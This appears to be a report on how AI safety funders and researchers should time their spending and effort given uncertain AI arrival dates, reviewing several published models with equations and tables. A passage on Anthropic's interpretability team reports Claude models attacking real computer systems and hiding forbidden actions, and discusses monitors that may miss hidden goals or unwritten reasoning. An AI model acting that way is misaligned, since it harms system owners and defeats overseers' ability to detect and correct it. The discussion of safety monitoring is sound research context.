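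Some of Ord's advice therefore holds up less well now. General recruiting made sense when the field was tiny and he expected it to have decades to grow. For someone who expects transformative AI within five years, the field-building most likely to help in time is persuading experienced managers, engineers and officials to change jobs, because they need months of preparation, while a student may need years.

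## Whether to plan for early or late arrival

In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt argued that preparing for the more likely arrival time of transformative AI can be a mistake. If AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each may make a large difference. If it arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem, and one more adds little. Someone who sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years and an 80% chance of later arrival should therefore multiply each probability by the scenario's leverage, meaning the difference her effort makes if that scenario happens.

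### Why effort counts for more where there is less of it

Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe might take anything from 10 to 100,000 person-years of work, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. A field that does 100 person-years of work then has a 25% chance of having done enough. At 1,000 person-years the chance is 50%, and at 10,000 it is 75%. Each of these tenfold increases adds 25 percentage points, but the first takes 900 more person-years and the second takes 9,000.

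In general, if the difficulty lies somewhere between a and b in this way, the chance that x units of work are enough is

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and one more unit raises that chance by

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(b/a)).

Since ln(b/a) does not depend on x, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x. In the example, an extra person-year adds about 0.011 percentage points if the total is 1,000 person-years and a tenth of that if the total is 10,000.

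Here x is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work they haven't started. Diminishing returns to this total are a reason to favour scenarios in which it will be small, but not a reason to spread work out over time.

### Two models with opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years, so by 2035, with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. His first model covers only the direct value of extra work, and assumes that this work doesn't change how much anyone else does. The value of work aimed at early arrival, divided by the value of work aimed at late arrival, is then the product of three ratios:

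- the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival;
- the relevance of today's work to the early scenario divided by its relevance to the late one, which allows for nearsightedness;
- the total work people will have done by a late arrival divided by the total by an early one.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios, and a fourth for his second model.

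| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by arrival, late ÷ early | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. On these estimates, early arrival is much less likely than late arrival, but work aimed at it is still worth about three times as much as work aimed at late arrival.

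The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. Adding 1% to the work done so far then adds 1% to the total at any later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so its value no longer depends on the arrival date. The same effort adds a larger percentage where people have done less so far, which makes the value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to late arrival, 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. On this model, work aimed at late arrival is therefore worth about one and a half times as much.

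Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work aimed at one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work aimed at the other, so an unusually good project for either will often be better than an ordinary project for the other. He also saw weak support for giving more attention to early arrival, and suggested separate efforts for the two scenarios instead of one strategy for both.

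The inputs can't support much more than that. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. No one colleague may have held all the extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates also came from people at one institute, who had discussed the probabilities beforehand.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which is η = 1 in Sempere's family of curves. At η = 0.5, ten times as much work lowers the value of the next unit only by a factor of 3.2, and the first model gives 1.04, practically a tie. The model gives 0.33 at η = 0, where returns don't diminish, and 33 at η = 2. With the median inputs, early arrival comes out ahead only if η is above about 0.48.

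The logarithmic curve is reasonable for someone who can't tell within several orders of magnitude how hard the problem is, but it would be a poor guide for someone who knew that the problem needed about 5,000 person-years. She should ignore an early scenario in which the field will manage only 500 person-years, and plan for a late one in which it will otherwise fall just short of 5,000. An S-shaped curve for the chance of success, like Cook and Corlouer's, can similarly favour the late scenario.

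Uncertainty about how crowded the field will become also strengthens the case for planning for late arrival. Suppose people will have done either 100 or 1,900 units of work by a late arrival, with equal probability. The average is 1,000, but an extra unit is worth so much more in the first case that its expected value is the same as if the total were certain to be 190. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one should therefore average 1/x rather than x, where x is the total amount of work. A planner who uses a single best guess for future effort will undervalue work aimed at late arrival.

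He suspected that people neglected early arrival partly because they hate looking silly. If somebody spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the work will look wasted, even if it was a good bet. His early period runs until 2035, so preparing for early arrival may still prove useful, although the median ratio of 0.22 gives that period only an 18% share of the probability.

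### The same sum in late 2026

Forecasts of arrival have changed a lot since then, some of them within 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3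 times. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Recent experience gives little reason to dismiss these forecasters for expecting AI sooner than many others do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This 18-month record is weaker evidence about when AI will transform the world, because that also depends on factories, laws and how quickly people adopt AI.

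Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in the following twenty years, ignoring the possibility that it comes later or never. She doesn't go above 60% because a superhuman AI researcher isn't yet transformative AI, and because governments or companies may slow development. Her probability ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

She can keep Cotton-Barratt's median of 1.5 for relevance. His factor of ten for total work also remains plausible. If the total grows by 21% a year, the rate at which the number of technical safety staff has grown since 2010, it will be about ten times as large in 2040 as in 2028. The direct-value model then gives

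1.5 × 1.5 × 10 = 22.5

in favour of early arrival. For someone who puts only 20% on arrival by 2030, it still gives 3.75. With these inputs, the early scenario stays ahead until its probability falls to one in sixteen.

The growth model gives a less certain answer. Multiplying the new probability ratio by the old median of 3 gives 4.5, which now favours early arrival as well. But the 3 was based on a belief that most work up to 2015 had concerned late arrival, and much of today's work concerns current AI systems. If three quarters of all work so far would help mainly with an early arrival, the ratio is 1/3 instead of 3, and the model gives 0.5, which favours late arrival. Counting how much existing work fits each scenario would therefore be more useful than slightly adjusting the probabilities again.

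Neither sum allows for research done by AI, which could make the human total unimportant in both scenarios.

### The case for later scenarios

In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought challenged the common view that short timelines offer more leverage. They compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, without considering how likely each is. They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. But they think the usual argument leaves out several advantages of later arrival.

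If transformative AI arrives late, resources have time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. There would also be time to start large projects and train people to run them. Strategic understanding should improve too, since researchers have only in the last few years begun to analyse in depth some plausible dangers, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup.

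This growth can cancel the crowding in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If a funder's savings grow as fast as the field's total resources, she can still add the same percentage to that total in 2035 as in 2027, and so do the same good. A researcher's hours don't grow in this way.

But other people's resources may grow faster than hers. If transformative AI arrives later, governments and other philanthropists will have had longer to notice the risk of takeover and pay for work on it. MacAskill and Taylor also expect the risk to be lower, which leaves less of it to remove. And people who work on AI safety currently have close ties to the leading AI companies, which will be worth less if governments take control of the main projects or if China moves ahead.

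MacAskill and Taylor's most distinctive point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. They each estimated the chance of four further successes, assuming that AI has not taken over and that the successes higher in the table have happened.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
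| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
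| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both found the 2035 scenario best. In the 2027 scenario, a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the 2045 scenario, China is more likely to lead, and they expect power to be more concentrated under an authoritarian government. They estimate that the future is about 30 to 50% more valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55 to 90% more valuable than if it arrives in 2045. The 90% figure should be lower, because Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.

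The two disagree by a factor of about five on how good the 2027 future would be, but their ratios between dates are similar. This agreement is only limited support for the ratios, because the two worked on the exercise together. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. Even if the ratios are right, they are small compared with the other factors. Dividing the illustrative 22.5 by 1.5 still leaves a factor of 15 in favour of planning for early arrival.

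MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on who is acting. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario if she could lower the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once could do this. Funders probably couldn't, because talent would be scarcer than money in the 2027 scenario, so MacAskill and Taylor think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover focus on the longest timelines, where a takeover is less likely to make their work worthless.

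Some projects only make sense on one kind of timeline. Reaching out to school pupils, or backing a candidate for junior political office who may rise later, does little good if AI research is automated by the end of 2027. Detailed plans for using existing safety methods are most valuable in that case.

### How well work carries over

Comparing leverage date by date can mislead, because a project aimed at one arrival date may still help at another. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because he expected work aimed at early arrival to transfer fairly well if AI comes late. He thought work aimed at late arrival would in practice transfer less well if AI comes early. He estimated about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

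Planning for early arrival could be worth much more than planning for late arrival, because early-focused work may keep more of its value if the timing turns out wrong. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and a project does one unit of good if AI arrives when its planners expected. An early-focused project keeps half its value if AI comes late, while a late-focused one keeps a tenth if AI comes early. The expected value is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for the early-focused project and 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 for the late-focused one. The two would be equal if effort did 1.8 times as much good in the late scenario as in the early one.

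These shares are invented, and the true ones depend on what remains useful later. MacAskill and Taylor agree that work for short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but the findings may not last as well. A team that spends two years building monitors for current models may have better researchers in 2035, but its monitors may no longer be useful. The argument is therefore stronger for projects that train people or produce general tools than for those whose only value is a result about one generation of AI.

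Others on the forum made a simpler argument about order, which is that people must do work for an early arrival now but can postpone work for a late one and start it if AI turns out to be slow. MacAskill and Taylor answer that some late-focused work loses value if it is postponed. Recruiting takes years to compound, and they expect building a strong AI safety community in China to take a long time. The argument from order is strong for a study that a team could do equally well in 2030, but weak for the first step in a ten-year programme.

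The forum commenter also thinks that early arrival is riskier, and that work usually makes more difference in riskier worlds. If the two scenarios are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% with early arrival and 2% with late, early arrival accounts for ten elevenths of the total risk. But if the chance of catastrophe with early arrival is 99% and nobody can do much about it, the better opportunities may be in the late scenario, where success is still possible. Two people with the same timelines can therefore sensibly plan for different dates because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

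### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. For a long time, Anthropic's team mainly aimed to understand this process completely, by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

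Some of Lindsey's reasons are problems Anthropic already has. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Supervisors can often learn this from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while methods that translate a network's internal activity into text have made good progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these methods, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

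These reasons would hold to some extent whenever transformative AI arrived, so the decision doesn't depend entirely on expecting it early. Still, the plan suits an early arrival better than a late one. A team that expected twenty more years could reasonably put most of its effort into a complete account, even if that work did nothing for the models of 2027.

The team no longer focuses mainly on understanding models completely, though it still does basic research on how they think and generalise. This could be a serious loss, because a complete account of a network might show that it has no hidden goals. A monitor that raises no alarm is weaker evidence, because it may have missed something.

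The loss is larger because other teams have made similar choices. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that each researcher who leaves the old problem makes an additional researcher on it more valuable, as long as the problem can be solved.

Understanding the inside of neural networks may be easier than Anthropic's team came to believe. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In one early image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements,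 99 to 100% of those neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still some way from explaining how a whole language model makes a decision. But the result is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing that older aim.

Long research programmes might do some good even if transformative AI arrives too soon for them to finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an incomplete programme can guide AIs that later do the research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This reason is weaker for a programme that is already well documented, because AIs could continue it from the published papers. Further human work would add most where it makes the programme easier to continue, for instance by devising tests of whether a proposed explanation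 of a neural network is correct.

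## Calculating the best spending schedule

A funder who has chosen probabilities for different arrival dates must still turn them into a yearly budget. Published models for this produce schedules ranging from spending nothing for decades to spending a third of the fund each year. Much of the difference comes from a few assumptions, which a simple case can illustrate.

### A case with an exact answer

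This illustrative case is simpler than any of the published models. Transformative AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, and savings earn a return of r a year. A funder who spends at a rate of x adds x^η to the stock of research each year, with η between 0 and 1. Each unit of research raises the chance of success by the same amount, and money is worthless once transformative AI arrives.

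A higher η made returns diminish faster in Sempere's curves, but here it makes them diminish more slowly, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. Their guess of 0.3 for research corresponds to 0.7 on Sempere's scale, which means that doubling the budget produces only 23% more research.

On the best schedule, the last dollar does equal good at every date. A dollar saved for t years grows to e^(rt) dollars, and the research it buys comes in time with probability e^(−ht). To keep the last dollar's value equal, spending has to grow at a rate of (r − h)/(1 − η) a year. If the funder always spends the same share s of her fund, both the fund and her spending grow at a rate of r − s. Setting these two rates equal gives

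s = (h − ηr) / (1 − η).

The table uses η = 0.3 and a return of 8.5%, roughly what American stocks have earned. Its last two columns show how much more good spending the best share does than following each of two simple rules.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Best yearly share | Gain over spending 4% a year | Gain over spending only the returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 3.5% | 0.2% | 9% |
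| 10% | 7 years | 10.6% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 3 years | 32% | 38% | 16% |

The funder should run down her fund if the yearly chance of arrival, h, is higher than the return on savings, r, and let it grow if the chance is lower. If h is below ηr, which is 2.55% here and corresponds to a median wait of about 27 years, waiting is always better than spending. That result is a sign that the assumptions no longer hold, since no fund earns 8.5% a year for ever.

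An approximate answer is often good enough. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a funder who spends half or twice the best share loses only about 5% of the good her money could do.

This case also shows that obsolescence is a stronger reason to wait when the arrival date is easier to predict. Suppose research loses 3% of its value each year. With a 10% yearly chance of arrival, any piece of research will on average keep 77% of its value until it is needed, whether the funder pays for it now or in ten years. Obsolescence then lowers the value of all research equally and leaves the best schedule unchanged. If the funder knew the arrival date, later research would have less time to lose value, and her spending should rise by about 16% a year until then.

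### Money left over after arrival

In the exact case, money is worthless after transformative AI arrives. Michael Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, assumed that it would still be useful. In his model, all donors to AI safety act together and decide once a decade, for two centuries, how much to spend. They don't know when AGI will come or how much research is needed to make it safe. Dickens gives each of these quantities a log-normal distribution, so it is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, the donors' remaining money goes to humanity, and its value is the logarithm of the amount. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

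| Median arrival | Best spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Little or nothing at first, about 3% a year at the peak, then less |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The rates are low partly because donors in the model can put leftover money to other uses. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes the whole fund at once. Valuing leftover money makes sense for a donor who supports other causes, but less sense for a fund that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe. The model's decade-long steps are too coarse for anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years, because they can't show whether to spend in the first year or the ninth.

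When a reader asked about labour, Dickens suggested treating field-building as saving. He supposed that the field has 1% of the labour it will probably need, that field-building increases this labour by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date of transformative AI is 2050. The model's best schedule then puts all labour into field-building until 2050 and about 30% of each decade's labour into research after that. Since a researcher who works this year can also work next year, Dickens tried a second version in which labour used for research shrinks by only 3% a year, as people retire or quit. It gave the same schedule for the first three decades, though he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

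The model's answer for labour is hard to believe. Growth of 20% a year for thirty years would make the field about 240 times as large, taking it from the roughly 400 people who worked on AI safety in 2022 to about 95,000. In the model, recruitment has no ceiling and continues even though nobody does any research, which Ord thought extremely hard to sustain.

### Cook and Corlouer's equations

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money buys two things. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems that the funder controls. Influence is the degree of control over how developers build AGI, through personal contacts or laws, for example. The funder has money M, research R and influence I, and spends x a year on research and y a year on influence. With the symbols simplified, the three change as follows:

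dM/dt = r·M − x − y

dR/dt = x^η · R^α − λ·R

dI/dt = c · y^θ · I^β − μ·I

The funder's money grows with investment returns and shrinks as it is spent. The exponents η and θ set how quickly returns to spending diminish. If α or β is positive, the funder's existing stock of research or influence makes the next unit cheaper, and if it is negative, the stock makes the next unit more expensive. Each year, research loses a share λ of its value and influence loses a share μ. The factor c falls over time because influence becomes more expensive as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

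Research and influence combine into a single level of preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well research and influence over AI developers can replace each other. With guessed values of γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, ten units of each give a preparedness of 10, while twenty units of research with no influence give only 3.6.

If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

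Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder wants to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is the yearly risk that something else, such as another catastrophe, makes the work useless.

To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory. They give each stock a shadow price, meaning the amount by which one more unit of it at that moment would raise U. With v_M, v_R and v_I for the three prices, they define

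H = Q·p·e^(−dt) + v_M·dM/dt + v_R·dR/dt + v_I·dI/dt.

The best schedule meets three conditions:

- a small change in x or y leaves H unchanged, so the last dollar does as much good in research as in influence or savings;
- each shadow price changes at minus the rate at which H rises with its stock, for example dv_R/dt = −∂H/∂R;
- at the end of the planning period, no money is left, and more research or influence would be worth nothing.

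A computer then looks for a path that satisfies all three. It may find one that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the published schedules may not be optimal.

The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website has some errors in its equations. It gives the success curve as 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)) instead of the reciprocal of that expression. The printed form is always above 1, so it cannot be a probability. The second condition is missing its minus signs. For money, the correct equation is dv_M/dt = −r·v_M, so a dollar held later is worth less because it has less time to grow. Without the minus sign, it would be worth more. The influence equation subtracts a loss rate that the text sets at −0.25, so influence would grow when left alone.

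### Inputs and results

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook chose their values and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Corlouer did not necessarily endorse these values. These are the most important guesses, with Cook's 90% ranges:

| Input | Guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Money available for AI safety | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of that money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% |
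| Growth of that money later | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Exponent for research spending (η) | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Exponent for influence spending (θ) | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Yearly loss of research (λ) | 3% | 1–20% |
| Yearly loss of influence (μ) | 25% | 15–300% |
| Yearly risk from other causes (d) | 2% | 0.5–5% |

At these rates, influence loses half its value in under three years and research in 23. The research rate comes from Cook's guess that between 1% and 30% of the work on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Over those 28 years, that means a yearly loss of about 16% to 4%, though the text divides by 38 years and gives 12% for both ends. The chosen rate of 3% is therefore slightly lower than the most optimistic guess implies. The results in Paleka's contest paper were soon out of date, which suggests that some work loses value much faster.

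Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The chance of success also rises more slowly with preparedness in the harder cases. To reach a 50% chance, the funder needs about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

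The table shows the best average share to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain over always spending 2% on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.9%) | 5–9% (1.6%) |

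The last row shows ranges because the text gives different figures in different places. The best schedule was generally 5 to 15% better than spending only what the fund earned. At the time, funders were spending at most 3% a year.

When the problem is hard, the best spending rate depends most on when AGI is expected. This is probably because the first units of preparedness on the S-shaped curve do little good, so a funder with time to spare lets her money grow until she can reach the steep part. If AGI is likely by 2030, she has no time for that and should spend faster. A funder with ten times the money should also spend a much larger share of it each year, and in that run her discounted chance of success rises from 32% to 67%.

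Slower growth of the fund lowers the best spending rate in this model but raises it in the exact case. The curve may also explain this difference, since a funder who expects to stay poor may have to save for longer before her spending achieves much.

The highest spending rates would have been hard to carry out. In 2022, spending 35% of $4 billion would have meant $1.4 billion a year, about thirteen times what the two largest funders of AI safety were giving. Under the model's returns curve, this would have bought only about twice as much research. That estimate assumes a steady supply of slightly worse projects, but funders may run out of good projects or of people to check them. Cook and Corlouer accept that a lack of grantmakers and large projects was holding funders back, but their model keeps the returns to spending fixed over time. If funders can increase the supply of grantmakers and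 large projects, they have a reason to fund that first and raise their spending later.

The model also treats serial research oddly. To represent a field held up by a few hard problems, it makes each unit of research more expensive as the stock of research grows. This raised early spending, but so did making each unit cheaper as the stock grows. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that rising costs had this effect and did not explain it. Rising costs represent serial research poorly, because a funder can still get a result sooner by paying more.

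The best plan is sometimes to save despite short timelines or to spend heavily despite long ones. A funder whose median date for transformative AI is 2030 may still be right to save for a late arrival if success is nearly impossible now but within reach after decades of preparation, as long as other risks are low and influence either stays affordable or matters little. With a median of 2050, she may be right to spend heavily now if research can't replace influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive. She can buy research later, but she may lose the chance to build a relationship with a developer.

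Cook later ran a Monte Carlo simulation, trying many random combinations of inputs to find a spending rule that does well across all of them. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. These figures rest on few samples, but they are safer guides than any single cell of the table, because a real funder doesn't know which cell's assumptions are right. They suggest that funders in 2022 should have spent perhaps two or three times as much as they did, but not ten times as much.

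Small errors in timeline estimates don't matter much. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a funder whose median timeline is 2027 with one whose median is 2039. If they are wrong and switch to the right schedule, the first gains about 20% and the second gains 35 to 40%. But a funder who changes her probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing. Further research on timelines is therefore most useful to a funder who is very confident but could still change her mind.

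### A last burst of spending

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also added a warning period, in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will come and spends part of her remaining money at a constant rate. Spending 10% of that money over six months raised the discounted chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. A warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, perhaps because it has a similar effect to having more money.

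These gains aren't reliable, because Trammell found that they depend on the unit of money, which shouldn't affect what the money can buy. The model uses an exponent of 0.3 for ordinary research spending and 0.05 for research spending in the warning period, to reflect returns that diminish faster in an emergency. If a funder spends $100 million a year and the model counts money in millions, ordinary spending gives 100^0.3 ≈ 4.0 and warning spending gives 100^0.05 ≈ 1.3, so ordinary spending buys about three times as much. If the model counts the same money in billions, the figures are 0.50 and 0.89, so warning spending buys nearly twice as much.

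Cook later called the method "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results. He had suggested using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the result by a factor for how useful emergency spending is. The nine main cases avoid this problem because they leave out the warning period, and the Monte Carlo run avoids it by using the same returns before and during that period.

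It is also unclear whether a warning should raise or lower earlier spending. Cook expected the Monte Carlo run to favour faster spending without a warning, but the main model showed the opposite. Simple reasoning could support either answer. If a warning lets the funder use her savings at the last minute, she has more reason to save. But if she can spend only a tenth of them in time, she has little reason to hold back the other nine tenths.

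### Assets that grow and work that fades

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the choice between field-building and direct work. It has one stock of things that grow, K, such as people, skills, trust and money. The community can use up K at a rate of x to produce C, direct work that helps immediately but soon loses its value:

dK/dt = r·K − x

dC/dt = c · x^η − λ·C

An example of C is applying safety methods to the latest AI systems. The chance of success is again an S-shaped function, this time of C. The community's capacity K grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later. Direct work loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, so 61% of it is left after one year and 37% after two. The text mistakenly gives 37% as the figure for one year.

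Because capacity grows quickly and direct work loses value quickly, the best plan is to save most of the capacity until AGI is near. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the community should at first use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work, compared with 5 to 10% for a median of 2030. These rates are much lower than in the main model, although the best rates in both models are higher than what funders were spending at the time. Which model fits better depends on how long alignment research stays useful. Research takes 23 years to lose half its value in the main model, compared with under 17 months for direct work in the alternate model.

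In every case, the heaviest use of capacity begins after the single most likely arrival date. In the middle case, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060. On the log-normal curve that fits these figures, the most likely single year is about 2027, well before the median. Spending most of the capacity then would be odd, because most of the probability is still to come and capacity is growing by 20% a year or more. The late peak is therefore less strange than it seemed to one reader, who wondered whether the model was wrong because the greatest effort may well come too late.

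Still, a log-normal curve starting in 2022 gives very little probability to transformative AI arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer note that giving those years more probability would raise early spending. The plan also requires the community to be able to turn its capacity into direct work whenever it wants, but a field that has spent fifteen years recruiting and teaching may need a year or two to learn how to do that work.

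### When other people also spend

In all these models, one decision-maker controls the whole budget. Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was broadly right for someone in that position, although he found errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. But a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider what other funders will do, including how they may react to her. Trammell's own work treats this problem as a game, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions.

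In the six-unit example from the start of this report, the best plan for the whole budget was to spend two units early and four late. Now suppose one funder controls two of the units and somebody else controls the other four. If the other person will spend everything early, the first funder should save both of her units, which would do 22 units of good late but only 1 early. If the other person will save everything, she should spend both of hers early, which would do 14 units of good instead of 6. In both cases, she would be wrong to spend a third of her money early just because that is the best share for the whole field.

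Cook replied that a single budget was a reasonable simplification, because funders of AI safety share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe and probably don't change AI companies' behaviour very much. The point about shared goals is still fairly strong while Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money. The point about companies' behaviour is weaker now that they may cut back their own safety work if donors pay for it.

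The best schedule also depends on what other donors will do. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, part of the 2026 dispute over whether large donors should save or spend, predicts that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI. If so, a donor who saves will have a smaller share of the total when she spends, so she should give more now. She should give less now if she expects other donors to spend too early.

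Cook and Corlouer think the greatest weakness of their model is leaving out research the funder doesn't pay for. They suggest that the omission doesn't matter if there is little such research, and that with a lot of it the funder's schedule doesn't matter. This overlooks the cases in between. On an S-shaped curve, a moderate amount of outside research may bring the field to the steep part, where the funder's money does the most good.

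The chance that outsiders solve the whole problem affects the funder's schedule in the same way as a higher chance of AGI arriving, because either event can make her savings useless. In the exact case with a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year, adding a 5% annual chance that outsiders make her research unnecessary raises the best share of her savings to spend from 10.6% to 17.8%.

### The models in 2026

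Several of the 2022 inputs are out of date. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt weeks after the model appeared. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a median of 2040 for AGI, and the earliest of the three medians in the main table was 2030. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even a median of 2030 is now about four years away instead of eight, which in the exact case means spending 21% a year.

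In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) built a simpler model for his own donations. He isn't sure whether early or late giving does more good, so he wants to give the same amount each year until money stops mattering. He would give 20% of his starting wealth each year if he knew he had five years, and 10% if he knew he had ten. If he thinks the two equally likely, he applies each plan to half of his money, which means giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

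With a median of seven years and a full range of possible dates, this method allocates about 20% of the starting wealth to the first year and less to each year after that. Dickens recommends repeating the calculation before every donation, since even the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet is new information. The method is easy to use, but it assumes that the reasons for giving early and late roughly balance instead of calculating which is better, and it leaves out investment returns.

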